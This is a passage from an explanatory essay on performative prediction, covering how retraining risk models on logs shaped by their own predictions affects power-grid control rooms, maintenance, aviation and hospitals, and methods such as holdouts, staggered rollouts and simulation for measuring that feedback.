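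Once operators used such an assistant, their logged actions would include its suggestions, creating the loop that Sühr and colleagues analyzed. The simulator would catch suggestions that endanger the grid, but not necessarily safe ones that wear out equipment, so the decline in control room B could happen here too. The researchers assumed that operators choose the cheapest action that keeps the grid secure, given what they know. That assumption is easier to defend for records from 2012 than for records from operators who have been accepting a machine's advice. But the paper describes a proposal, and the part the researchers had trained by then only estimated power flows on small standard test grids.

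Three years later, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), also from RTE, described a broader system in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, though it was still only a plan. The assistant would learn from operators' behavior and feedback and adapt to each person's way of working. They already warned that operators might come to rely on it and lose expertise. They also mention a common complaint in the industry that nobody properly monitors the consequences of operators' actions. An assistant trained under those conditions would have data on what operators did, but often not on whether those actions were good decisions.

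AI4REALNET, a European project that includes RTE and the Dutch grid operator TenneT, has continued this work. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) write that AI-based decision support in such control rooms "is still in its infancy." Their main example is GridOptions, which they describe as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. It offers TenneT's operators several plans for avoiding overloads the next day, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), GridOptions covers eight substations, and its suggested strategies could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 percent.

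GridOptions influences operators but doesn't learn from them, so this control room had no retraining loop to measure. It finds plans by optimization, using power-flow calculations. Leyli-abadi and colleagues list learning between operators and AI as something researchers still have to develop. If TenneT later trained a model on the operators' choices, the log would contain only plans they chose from the options GridOptions offered and plans they made themselves.

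More recent software comes closer to learning from the operators it influences. AI4REALNET (2026) lists "co-learning" among the components of its grid assistant AINETUS, and Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that anyone can now use the system. But according to LF Energy, which hosts the code, AINETUS's agents train in a simulator called Grid2Op. The co-learning component alone is not evidence that the system and operators have learned together in a control room.

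Researchers who train grid models by imitation have so far often used software as the teacher. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), for example, used two rule-based programs in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), a model trained only on the actions such a teacher chose copied its tendency to pick quick fixes that relieved one overload but left the grid in a worse position. A model trained on scores for all the workable actions did better than the teacher. Operators' logs resemble the first kind of data because they record the chosen action but not the alternatives that would also have worked. An experiment with human operators is needed to test whether models copy their habits as faithfully.

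### Repairs and failures

In predictive maintenance, a model uses sensor readings to predict which machines will break down, and technicians repair those first. This causes the same label loss as in the control room, and there is usually no simulator as good as the grid's.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 pumps, of which 50 would fail next month without repairs. The model flags 60 because they vibrate unusually, and 40 of them are among the 50. Technicians repair all 60, so the log records no failures among the vibrating pumps and 10 among the other 940. A model trained on that log would associate vibration with a lower risk of failure. It would stop flagging vibrating pumps, many would break down, and a model trained on those failures would flag them again.

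The engineers might instead record each repair as a failure. The next model would then predict certain failure for every vibrating pump, although the true rate is two in three. Later logs would not correct the error as long as technicians kept repairing every pump the model flags. Leaving out the repaired pumps doesn't work well either, because the next model would learn only from the 10 failures that the current one missed. Technicians can recover some of the missing labels by examining the parts they remove, but they can't tell from a worn part whether it would have lasted another month.

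In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on performative prediction, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe the same pattern in hospitals. A model predicts which patients will soon return after discharge, staff give those patients extra care, and some of them stay well. They call this concept shift, because the link between the facts of a case and its outcome has changed. Similarly, vibration in the plant used to precede a failure and now precedes a repair. The argument for maintenance is based on how such systems work, and the size of the effect in a given plant depends on how it records repairs and how many machines it lets run until they fail.

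### Advice for controllers and pilots

Air traffic controllers have to notice when two aircraft will come too close and redirect one of them. The MAHALO project built a machine-learning tool that suggests how to resolve these conflicts. According to *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, the researchers first recorded how each controller resolved conflicts in a simulator, then used those recordings to fit the tool to that controller. In a second round of simulations, the controllers received advice based on their own style, the group's average style or an optimized model.

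Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli report that, among 34 controllers, the match between the advice and a controller's own style affected how controllers resolved conflicts and how they accepted and rated the advice. This is direct evidence that controllers' behavior depends on which model they work with. If the researchers had retrained the tool on the second round, it would have learned partly from reactions to its own advice. They didn't, so the study doesn't show whether the tool and the controller would settle on a shared style, or whether that style would be good. A personal model would also have a noise problem, because all its data come from one controller.

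Designers of collision avoidance systems have to guess how pilots will react before they deploy anything. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. ACAS X, a newer family of such systems, uses a large table that scores the possible instructions in each situation, and the aircraft looks up these scores during flight. To compute the table, the designers assign a large penalty to near-collisions and a small one to each alert, then work out which instructions lead to the lowest expected penalty.

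That calculation needs a model of the pilot. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), ACAS X uses a geometric distribution for the delay before pilots respond, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of starting in every time step. In terms of performative prediction, the designers wrote down a distribution map and looked for the optimum instead of deploying a system and retraining it, so the result depends on how accurate their map is. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lists an assumed delay of five seconds for one instruction, "Do Not Climb." If that were the average and each step lasted one second, a pilot would have a 20 percent chance of starting to respond each second, and about 7 percent of pilots would still not have reacted after 12 seconds.

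Real pilots follow TCAS much less reliably than that. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* describes a study of nine million flight hours for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. Only 38 percent of the instructions were classified as followed. In 58 percent of cases, pilots either didn't follow the instruction or flew in the opposite direction. The results were much better 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots still didn't correctly follow almost a third of the instructions. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the controllers' federation IFATCA, puts the share who flew the opposite way at 34 percent.

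The 7 percent and almost a third reported at 12 seconds aren't strictly comparable, because the second figure includes pilots who reacted in time but climbed or descended too slowly, and it comes from TCAS rather than ACAS X. Still, a distribution of delays can't by itself represent a pilot who descends when told to climb. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) had already criticized TCAS for assuming a pilot who always responds in the same way, and it cited an earlier study in which pilots flew the opposite way in 23 percent of cases.

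*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, the summary of the Eurocontrol study, notes that the study didn't examine why pilots failed to comply. Some may have seen the other aircraft and judged that a collision was unlikely. If pilots have learned to do this from many needless alerts, their response depends on the system's design, and a system with fewer needless alerts might get better compliance than its designers assumed. To test this, researchers would have to compare pilots' responses to TCAS and ACAS X, which the Eurocontrol figures don't do.

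Pilots' reactions could still influence the design through the people who maintain it. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) models the chance of a response as dependent on the encounter. Londner and Moss warn that simulations which treat all encounters alike may underestimate the risk of collision. If designers refitted such a model to radar data every few years and recomputed the table, that would be repeated retraining with a very long interval. Pilots' responses may also improve between updates without any change to the collision logic. For instance, Airbus offers a function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews follow the instructions.

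### When the responders are software

In a data center, software predicts which servers will fail or run out of capacity, and engineers move work elsewhere before users notice. This keeps failures out of the log, as repairs do in the plant. Some companies now let AI agents do part of this work, such as diagnosing faults and restarting services. If a company trains both the predictor and the agent on its incident records, each learns from data that the other has shaped. As with maintenance, this feedback is inferred from how the systems work, and its strength would differ between companies.

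Agents could also change the shape of the response. A thousand copies of one agent may all step in at nearly the same predicted risk. The control room's linear response would then become a threshold, and retraining could alternate between two predictions. The Texas miners' behavior suggests how sharp a response can be when there is little hesitation. In the data that Charles River Associates reproduced, they cut their consumption almost instantly when the price of power spiked. Human habits also take weeks or months to change, whereas a company can replace every copy of an agent overnight, which would change the feedback strength b while the predictor stayed the same.

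## What does a stable point imply when operators are the population?

In the theory's standard examples, the population that reacts to the model is large, like a bank's loan applicants. A control room may have only twenty or thirty operators, and unlike loan applicants, they have a duty to notice when the model is wrong. With so few operators, it is less certain that retraining will reach a stable point. If it does, the operators' duty to catch errors limits what engineers can conclude from that stability.

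### Do the assumptions hold in a control room?

The slope b of the control room's straight-line response depends on how much the operators differ in the predicted risk at which they step in. Suppose again that stepping in cuts the chance of an overload by 25 percentage points, from 30 percent to 5. If the operators' thresholds are spread evenly over a range of w points, then b = −25/w within that range. A range of about 31 points gives the earlier value of −0.8. At 25 points, b reaches −1 and the basic theorem no longer guarantees convergence.

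Managers usually want every shift to respond alike, but a rule that makes operators more consistent also strengthens the feedback. If a procedure required operators to act somewhere between 15 and 20 percent, the range would narrow to 5 points and b would become −5. A prediction of 17.5 percent would still be stable, but each retraining would multiply any small error by five, and the predictions would end up alternating between 30 and 5 percent.

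Even if the thresholds differ widely, there may be too few people to produce a smooth average. For example, five crews might share the hours equally and act once the screens show 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 percent. The monthly overload rate then falls in steps, by 5 points for each crew that acts. If the screens show 20 percent, three crews act and the line overloads in 15 percent of the hours, but if they then show 15 percent, only two crews act and the rate returns to 20 percent. No prediction comes true, so retraining never settles, even though a straight line through the thresholds would have a b of about −0.83, at which one would expect it to converge. Real crews are less consistent than this, which would smooth the steps.

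Control rooms may also use several models at once. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study models that influence one another's data and whose owners all retrain them at the same time. Each entry in their "reflexivity matrix" is an upper bound on how far a change in one model can move the best fit for another. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which the whole network can amplify a disturbance per round in the long run, is below 1. With a single model, the spectral radius is the feedback ratio ρ.

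Suppose operators relieve line A by sending more power over line B, and relieve B by sending more over A. Showing a risk 10 points higher for one line lowers that line's overload rate by 6 points and raises the other's by 5. Either model would settle if the engineers retrained it alone, because its own b is −0.6. If they retrain both every month, the difference between the two predictions changes sign each time and grows by 10 percent, so the screens show A as the more dangerous line one month and B the next. Many weak influences can add up in the same way. If a one-unit change in any of ten models moves the best fit of every model, including its own, by 0.11, the spectral radius is 1.1.

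A network that fails this test isn't necessarily unstable, as Mahrous and Di Pietro note. The matrix contains only the sizes of the influences, not their signs, and influences with opposite signs may cancel. If warnings about A raised B's overload rate while warnings about B lowered A's, the matrix would be the same but the predictions would converge. In a network that passes, disturbances may still grow before they shrink.

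Staff and procedures change too, so the response that engineers measured last year may no longer exist. Hardt analyzes responses that vary over time and finds limits on what a record of retraining can reveal. The first two control-room logs gave b = −0.8 and s = 0.30, assuming that neither value changed between them. The same logs would also fit b = −0.5 and a stable signal that rose from 0.21 to 0.282, perhaps because of a new procedure.

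A model that is accurate in the control room where engineers test it can be wrong in the other rooms where they install it. *Performative Learning Theory* shows that in the worst case, the people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population makes them fail, which the paper calls an "empirical echo chamber". In the test room, with b = −0.8, the stable model shows an overload risk of 16.7 percent, and the line overloads at that rate. In a second room, where operators pay less attention to the screens, b is −0.2. The same model still shows 16.7 percent, but the line overloads in 26.7 percent of the hours.

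Engineers therefore can't assume that a control room's model will settle. It still might, especially if operators change their habits gradually, which damped the swings in the earlier examples.

### What a stable model leaves out

Once the model has settled, it is tempting to conclude that the control room is working well. The argument against this conclusion runs as follows:

1. Engineers retrain the model on records of operation under its own influence.
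2. Operators get used to the model and change how they work.
3. When the model is stable, new records give the engineers no reason to change it.
4. The loss doesn't measure the operators' attention, their manual skill or the system's spare margin, which matter mainly in rare events.
5. All of these can deteriorate while the model stays the same. A model that has stopped changing is therefore no evidence of safety.

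Step 3 follows from the definition of stability. Perdomo and colleagues consider it an advantage that stable models "eliminate the need for retraining". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write more cautiously that the data at a stable point "do not refute the optimality of the model", where optimality concerns only the loss the engineers chose.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explains why automation could make operators worse at the work that remains. An experienced operator brings an industrial process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has only watched an automated process for a long time may perform like a beginner when they take over. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the work requires more skill than normal.

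They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over suddenly has no time for this. Operators can't realistically pay close attention all along either. In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened.

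A model can fit its own data well and still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. The hospital uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefited most.

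Suppose, using invented numbers, that when the hospital treated everyone, 70 percent of patients with slow-growing tumors and 40 percent of those with fast-growing ones lived for six months. Without treatment, only 20 percent of patients with fast-growing tumors live that long. The model now separates the two groups better because the gap between their survival rates has grown from 30 to 50 points. If the hospital retrains it, the new model correctly predicts 20 percent survival for fast-growing tumors, and doctors keep withholding the treatment. The model is stable, but half of the patients with fast-growing tumors who would have lived for six months with treatment now die sooner.

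Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore object to the common advice to monitor a model's accuracy and update the model when accuracy falls, since a successful intervention can itself lower accuracy. They also prove, for a simple class of treatment policies, that a model whose predictions match the outcome rates both before and after deployment has changed nothing. In the control room, the stable prediction of 16.7 percent matches the log produced under it but not the original rate of 30 percent. A prediction that matched both logs would mean the operators were ignoring the screens.

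### One hour in ten thousand

Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 hours a sensor fails, and the screens show a risk of zero although the line is about to overload. An attentive operator notices the problem on other instruments and relieves the line in time. When the model was new, operators caught 90 percent of these failures. After several years of relying on it, they catch 40 percent. A missed failure adds 1 to the squared error, but a caught one adds nothing, because the screens showed 0 and no overload followed.

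| Errors caught | Errors missed per 10,000 hours | Contribution to the average loss | Average time between missed errors on one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 11.4 years |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.00006 | 1.9 years |

Missed errors are now six times as common, but the average loss has risen by only 0.00005. At the stable point, the average squared error is 0.139, and chance typically moves its monthly value by about 0.009, about 180 times the increase. Engineers would need about 100 million hours of data, or more than 11,000 years of records from one line, to reduce this chance variation to half the size of the increase.

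Retraining doesn't correct the problem either. The additional missed errors raise the logged overload rate by only 0.005 percentage points, so the next model still predicts 16.7 percent. If the engineers compare two models in live use, an improvement of 0.001 in ordinary hours would be twenty times as large as the effect of the additional missed errors, so they would choose the slightly more accurate model even if it made the operators much less watchful.

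Counting missed errors works far better than watching the average. In ten such cases, the attentive operators would be expected to miss one and the others six. But ten cases take more than 11 years to occur on one line, and the engineers would retrain the model well over a hundred times in that period. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes the same difficulty in software systems, which change so often that learned models go out of date before the rare events occur. The log may also omit caught errors, because they look like ordinary hours without an overload.

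### How strong is the argument?

The argument doesn't depend entirely on retraining, because operators could also lose skill while using a system that doesn't learn from them, such as GridOptions. But retraining can remove a warning sign. When the stable signal rose from 0.30 to 0.36 in the rollback example, each new model fitted its log. Without retraining, the prediction would have stayed at 16.7 percent while the overload rate was 22.7 percent, and someone might have investigated the gap. In the sensor example, there would be no noticeable gap with or without retraining, because the operators' decline affects only rare hours.

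Engineers can also change the loss so that rare events count for more. To outweigh the improvement of 0.001 in ordinary hours, a missed error would have to count at least 20 times as much as it does in the squared error. However, about 93 percent of monthly logs would contain no sensor failure, so the larger weight would have no effect on them. When a missed error did appear, it could dominate the log. With a weight of 1,000, a single missed error would raise the next prediction for every ordinary hour from 17 to 65 percent.

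Simulated cases avoid both problems, and power engineers have good simulators. Simulations can show how the model performs when a sensor fails, but estimating how often operators would catch the error requires operators to take part. As Bainbridge points out, "Unknown faults cannot be simulated", so simulation works best for failures that engineers already expect.

The same simulators can keep operators in practice. If regular training held the catch rate at 90 percent, the harm in the example would never occur. Bainbridge recommends simulator practice, or a short period of manual control in each shift, and says that training for unfamiliar faults should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. Some operators seem to want the practice. Bainbridge knew of a plant where they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. But the training costs money, and it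 is hardest to justify when the automation rarely fails. If operators did train regularly, the evidence of safety would be their exercise results, which engineers couldn't infer from a stable model.

Automatic protection may matter more than either skill or training. Suppose a device disconnects the line in time in 99 of every 100 cases that operators miss. Even with the lower catch rate, only 0.006 errors per 10,000 hours would cause damage, compared with 0.1 when skilled operators worked without the device. A control room with good protection and mediocre operators can therefore be safer than one that relies on experts. But disconnecting a line pushes its power onto others, and some systems, such as Bainbridge's example of an aircraft in flight, have no safe way to stop and must be kept stable. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the trend is out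 of control.

The argument also assumes that operators adapt for the worse, although people often improve on a model, as they did with the weaker models in the knapsack experiment. Research on the degree of automation (DOA), or how much of a task a machine takes over, addresses this more directly. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes their earlier analysis of 18 studies. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about the state of the system and performed worse when the automation failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Few of the studies involved professional operators in realistic settings.

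Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation never failed. It guided operators through test procedures, and the failure was a plant valve that didn't close. The study also had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance. The operators' own ratings did follow the predicted pattern. The result still suggests that working support may do no harm when the equipment fails, but it doesn't cover a case where the screens are wrong, as in the sensor example.

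*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) did test failures of the automation itself. In the study, 204 students had to keep simulated aircraft apart. One version of the automation only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, while the other resolved the conflicts by changing an aircraft's altitude. Each version missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took longer to resolve the missed conflicts.

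Contrary to expectation, however, when students trusted the automation more than they usually did, they later resolved more of the missed conflicts. The automation also failed far more often than in the control room, at one in five conflicts instead of once in 10,000 hours. People who see a failure about every 15 minutes have good reason to stay alert, so the study may understate the problem for rare failures. It also involved students in sessions of a few hours, so it can't show how years of use would affect professionals.

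Finally, a model that keeps changing can itself be dangerous. With b = −1.2, every second month the screens showed no risk while the line overloaded in 30 percent of the hours. A model that has settled at 13.6 percent avoids this, so its stability is evidence against one kind of failure. The claim that a stable model is no evidence of safety is therefore too strong, though it does hold for the operators' catch rate, which could be 90 or 40 percent under the same stable model.

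### Drift toward the safety boundary

Safety researchers had a theory of gradual, unnoticed decline long before performative prediction. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unacceptable performance, which can mean an accident. Within these boundaries, people are free to vary how they work. They look for ways to save effort, and managers press them to save money. Both pressures push work away from the economic and workload boundaries and toward the boundary of unacceptable performance.

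Backup protections make this movement harder to see. When a system has several defenses, breaching one has no immediate visible effect, so under constant cost pressure the defenses tend to decay. Each person's safe limit also depends on what others have already done. Rasmussen's example is a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Different parts of the organization had made decisions about design, cargo, passenger numbers and schedules, with people trying to reduce costs in their own area, and it was hard for any of them to see how their decisions combined. In the control room, a device that stops 99 percent of the errors operators miss would likewise hide most of their decline.

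Adding a safety margin may not help for long, because people adapt to it. If the warning model prevents many overloads, managers might use the improvement to run the line closer to its limit. In Rasmussen's view, the result then depends on how well the system can recover once someone crosses the boundary.

*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applies the theory to hospitals. It represents a hospital's current way of working as an operating point that moves within the boundaries. Stable systems make small movements, far from the accident boundary if they are low-risk and close to it if they are high-risk. Unstable systems make large jumps that can take them suddenly from low to high risk. "Stable" therefore describes the size of the movements, not the distance from an accident. That distance is hard to know, because only accidents show unambiguously where the boundary lies. During long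 periods without accidents, an organization may gradually accept working closer to the boundary.

A performatively stable model could belong to either kind of stable system. At a fixed point, retraining no longer changes the model, but drift is a movement of the whole organization and can continue after the model has stopped changing. Rasmussen's drift comes from pressure to save effort and money, whereas retraining can reach a fixed point without anyone cutting corners. Where retraining ends up depends on the loss and on how people respond, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect an accident.

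The two processes can also work together. Suppose each shift has two operators, each of whom would independently catch 70 percent of the model's errors, so together they would catch 91 percent. After a year in which the model hardly changes, managers decide that one operator is enough. If that person still relieves the line as often in ordinary hours, the log looks the same and retraining produces the same model. But the share of errors missed has risen from 9 to 30 percent, and if the remaining operator's skill then fades, that share rises further.

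Drift can continue even at a stable point as Brown and colleagues define it, where both the model and the data have stopped changing. The data include only what the log records, and staffing levels and the ability to handle a rare failure can keep changing without being logged.

Rasmussen argued that models of risk should cover very rare conditions as well as average performance. He thought the most promising remedy was to identify the boundaries of safe operation, make them visible to workers, and let workers practice near them. The control room screens show the risk of an overload in the next hour, but not how likely the operators would be to notice an error in that number.

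## How can the feedback be measured and limited?

Engineers who retrain a model already have some of the data they need to estimate the strength of its feedback. Hardt shows that three consecutive models are enough if the response is linear and stays the same. The first three models in the control room predicted 0.30, 0.06 and 0.252, so

b = (p₃ − p₂)/(p₂ − p₁) = (0.252 − 0.06)/(0.06 − 0.30) = −0.8.

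The formula works because each new prediction is the overload rate from the latest log. The second prediction is s + b·p₁ and the third is s + b·p₂. Subtracting the second from the third removes s and leaves b times the previous change. Once the engineers know b, they can calculate s as 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.30 and the stable prediction as 0.30/1.8, or 0.167. They can then deploy that prediction instead of retraining about ten more times. If the model makes different predictions for different kinds of hours, they can repeat the calculation for each kind whose prediction has changed.

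The logs also have to be long enough. With a month of data in each, this estimate of b would typically be off by about 0.08 through chance alone. After twelve retrainings, consecutive predictions differ by less than 2 percentage points, and the typical error in b rises to more than 1. The best time to measure the feedback is therefore at the start, while the predictions still change a lot between retrainings.

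### When conditions change between logs

The estimate can be badly wrong if anything else changes in the meantime. Let s₁ and b₁ describe the control room under the first model, and s₂ and b₂ under the second. Hardt's formula for this case is

p₃ − p₂ = b₂(p₂ − p₁) + (b₂ − b₁)p₁ + (s₂ − s₁).

The engineers see only the three predictions, so they can't tell how much each term contributed.

| What happened | Predictions | Estimated b | Actual b |
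|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changed | 0.30, 0.06, 0.252 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| A heat wave raised s to 0.36 | 0.30, 0.06, 0.312 | −1.05 | −0.8 |
| Operators began to respond less | 0.30, 0.06, 0.264 | −0.85 | −0.6 |
| Operators adapted halfway each month | 0.30, 0.12, 0.138 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| The overload rate reached zero | 0.30, 0, 0.30 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

After the heat wave, the engineers would wrongly conclude that retraining can't converge. When operators respond less, the feedback looks slightly stronger than before, because the extra overloads look like a reaction to the lower prediction. Gradual adaptation is the most misleading case. The engineers would still calculate the right stable prediction, 0.136, but they would think that operators hardly react to the screens. If they then retrained less often, the predictions could start to cycle.

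Comparing different predictions over the same period avoids the problem with the weather. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method called "predicting from predictions", which trains a second model to predict the outcome from the facts of the case and the prediction that people saw. The engineers must have recorded those predictions, which usually also need to vary in ways that the facts of the case don't explain. If the screens always show the same number in the same conditions, the data can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the conditions. Juan Perdomo and others used this approach to test whether an early warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin changed the outcomes it predicted.

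Random variation is the most reliable way to separate the two effects. Suppose the screens show either 10 percentage points more or 10 points less than the stable prediction, chosen at random every hour. The engineers could then estimate b to within about 0.1 in less than two months. With a variation of 2 points in each direction, the same precision would take about four years. But the larger variation means deliberately giving operators too little warning half the time. Hourly variation also measures only their immediate reaction, and habits may take months to change.

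Fybish and Susnjak list another method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which is designed to detect changes in a data stream and determine whether the model caused them. This would help engineers decide whether they have a feedback problem.

### Training on cases without a prediction

Even with a perfect estimate of b, researchers must still decide which risk the model should predict. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) considers a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions and shows that a certain drug raises the risk. Doctors see the score and take patients off the drug. If researchers then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is, because many of those patients had stopped taking it. Once the new score replaces the old one, doctors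 have less reason to stop the drug.

Liley and colleagues call this naive updating. They show that observed performance can worsen even when the method of fitting the score improves. An organization might then reject a better method because its results look worse.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) also argues that convergence doesn't solve the problem, because a stable score predicts the risk that remains after doctors have responded to the score. In its example, a patient's risk is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, a stable score might be about 30 percent. The patient then gets a milder treatment than the untreated risk would justify, however cheap the full treatment is.

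One remedy is a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of cases for which nobody sees a score. Researchers train the next model only on this group, so the old model doesn't influence the new one. Training on people who received a score but no treatment isn't enough, because doctors had reasons not to treat them.

The engineers could blank the control-room screens in randomly chosen hours. If operators treat a blank screen like a displayed risk of zero, the line would overload in 30 percent of these hours, which gives s. In the remaining hours, the screens would show the stable prediction of 0.167, and the line would overload 16.7 percent of the time. The engineers could then use a single month of data to calculate b as (0.167 − 0.30)/0.167, or −0.8. A heat wave during that month would affect both groups of hours equally.

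If they also trained each new model only on the blank-screen hours, it would predict 0.30 every time, and retraining would no longer cycle at any value of b. Operators would need to know that 0.30 is the risk if they do nothing. With 0.30 on the screens, the line would overload in only 6 percent of hours, so the warnings would seem exaggerated. If stepping in lowers the chance of an overload from 30 to 5 percent, as in earlier examples, operators would step in during 96 percent of hours, compared with 53 percent at the stable prediction. They might tire of this and start ignoring the screens.

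### How large a holdout needs to be

A small holdout gives an inaccurate model, while a large one leaves many people without the benefit of a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for N people, n of them in the holdout, as

total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person with a score trained on n cases. Suppose k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost with a perfectly trained score and a/n is the cost of its remaining errors. The total is then lowest at

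n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)).

Four times as many people therefore need a holdout only twice as large, and its share of the population halves.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, or about 400,000 pregnancies per update. One of their two algorithms estimated the best holdout size at 10,271 (90 percent confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438) and the other at 13,313, both about 3 percent of the pregnancies. The original patient data weren't public, so they used synthetic data for part of the calculation. They advise erring toward a larger holdout, since results worsen faster when it is too small than when it is too large.

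### Is it safe to switch off the warnings?

One power line provides far fewer cases. To estimate the 30 percent rate with a typical error of 1 percentage point, the engineers would need about 2,100 hours with blank screens. The line would overload about 280 more times in those hours than if the screens showed the stable prediction. Spreading the hours over fifty lines would leave the total number of additional overloads about the same. A real model also has to distinguish many kinds of hours, which takes more data.

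Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend holdouts on the grounds that a holdout limits the harm from a missing score to one group, while naive updating gives everyone an inaccurate score. They prove that, in a simplified setting where the true risk drifts over time, total harm grows at least in proportion to the population size N under naive updating or no updating, but only as N^(2/3) with a well-chosen holdout and update schedule.

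But they assume that going without a score does limited harm. They acknowledge that if even one case without a score is unacceptable, people have to use a score that is clearly less accurate than it could be. A power line whose failure could black out a city comes close to this case. The objection is weaker where automatic protection would disconnect the line in time, or where an overload only shortens the life of the equipment.

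Blank-screen hours could also keep operators in practice, a benefit that the medical argument doesn't include. Bainbridge recommended short periods of manual control for this purpose. If the engineers chose the times at random, these periods could also serve as a holdout, showing how well today's operators manage alone, which may be worse than before the screens arrived. A second person could watch the hidden prediction and step in when the line got close to its limit. However, each rescue would again remove an outcome from the log, so the engineers would have to work out what would have happened without it.

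Operators may also remember what the screens usually show in similar conditions and act on that, as the clinician in Toronto did. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning different staff to the two groups. In a control room with twenty or thirty operators, this would leave few people in each group, and any difference in skill between the groups would look like an effect of the model.

### Staggered rollout, action records and simulation

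Engineers can estimate b without withholding warnings by introducing each new model in a few control rooms first while the others keep the old one. Suppose one room shows a prediction of 0.30, an otherwise identical room shows 0.06, and a heat wave raises s to 0.36 in both. Their overload rates are 12 and 31.2 percent. Dividing the difference between these rates by the difference between the predictions gives the correct b of −0.8, because the heat wave raised both rates equally and cancels out.

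Real control rooms differ from one another, and a company may have only a few of them. They can also affect each other, since relieving a line in one region may load a line in the next. *Performative Learning Theory* gives an example of this kind of rollout, in which a company tests a navigation app in San Francisco before releasing it in the whole Bay Area. The company can measure the share of test users who changed their route because of the app, and use it to estimate how many people will do so elsewhere. The paper proves that the more the model changes people's behavior, the weaker the guarantee on how well results from the sample carry over, so a staggered rollout is least reliable when the feedback is strong.

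Engineers could also record what operators do and correct for it. Liley and colleagues list this as a remedy, but it requires observing each case several times, before and after people act. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues doubt that such records are enough in complex settings, because it is hard to tell how much the score influenced a decision. An operator who relieves a line after seeing a warning might have done so anyway. Managers could prescribe the response to each warning, which would make the warning's effect easier to calculate, but a uniform response also strengthens the feedback.

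Records are much more useful when combined with a physical model. At the stable prediction, operators step in during 533 of every 1,000 hours. A power-flow simulation could rerun each of those hours without the intervention and would show overloads in about 160 of them. Adding the 140 overloads in the other hours gives 300, the original rate of 30 percent. The engineers can then recover s, and from it b, without withholding any warnings. The method works even if operators step in mainly during the most dangerous hours, because it reruns every hour in which they stepped in.

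The simulation has to be accurate, though moderate errors do little harm here. If it missed 5 percent of the real overloads and reported false ones in 5 percent of the safe hours, the estimate would be 31 percent instead of 30. Choosing which interventions to remove is a more serious problem. Removing routine actions along with those prompted by a warning would give the risk with nobody on duty, which is higher than s. Operators would therefore have to record why they acted, and these reasons were not consistently recorded in RTE's archives.

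Simulation seems the best of these methods for a power line over the next hour, since the physics is well understood and there is little time for other events to interfere. It could also work in a plant with a good model of its temperatures and pressures. It is less suited to predicting when a worn pump will fail, where a small holdout of machines whose failure would cost little may be more practical.

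### What it costs to search for the optimum

These methods measure how strong the feedback is near the predictions engineers have tried. Unless the response is linear, engineers need to experiment with other predictions to find the performatively optimal model.

Researchers measure the cost of such experiments by regret, which here means the total extra loss compared with using the optimal model from the start:

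Regret = sum over all deployed models of [PR(θ) − PR(θ_PO)].

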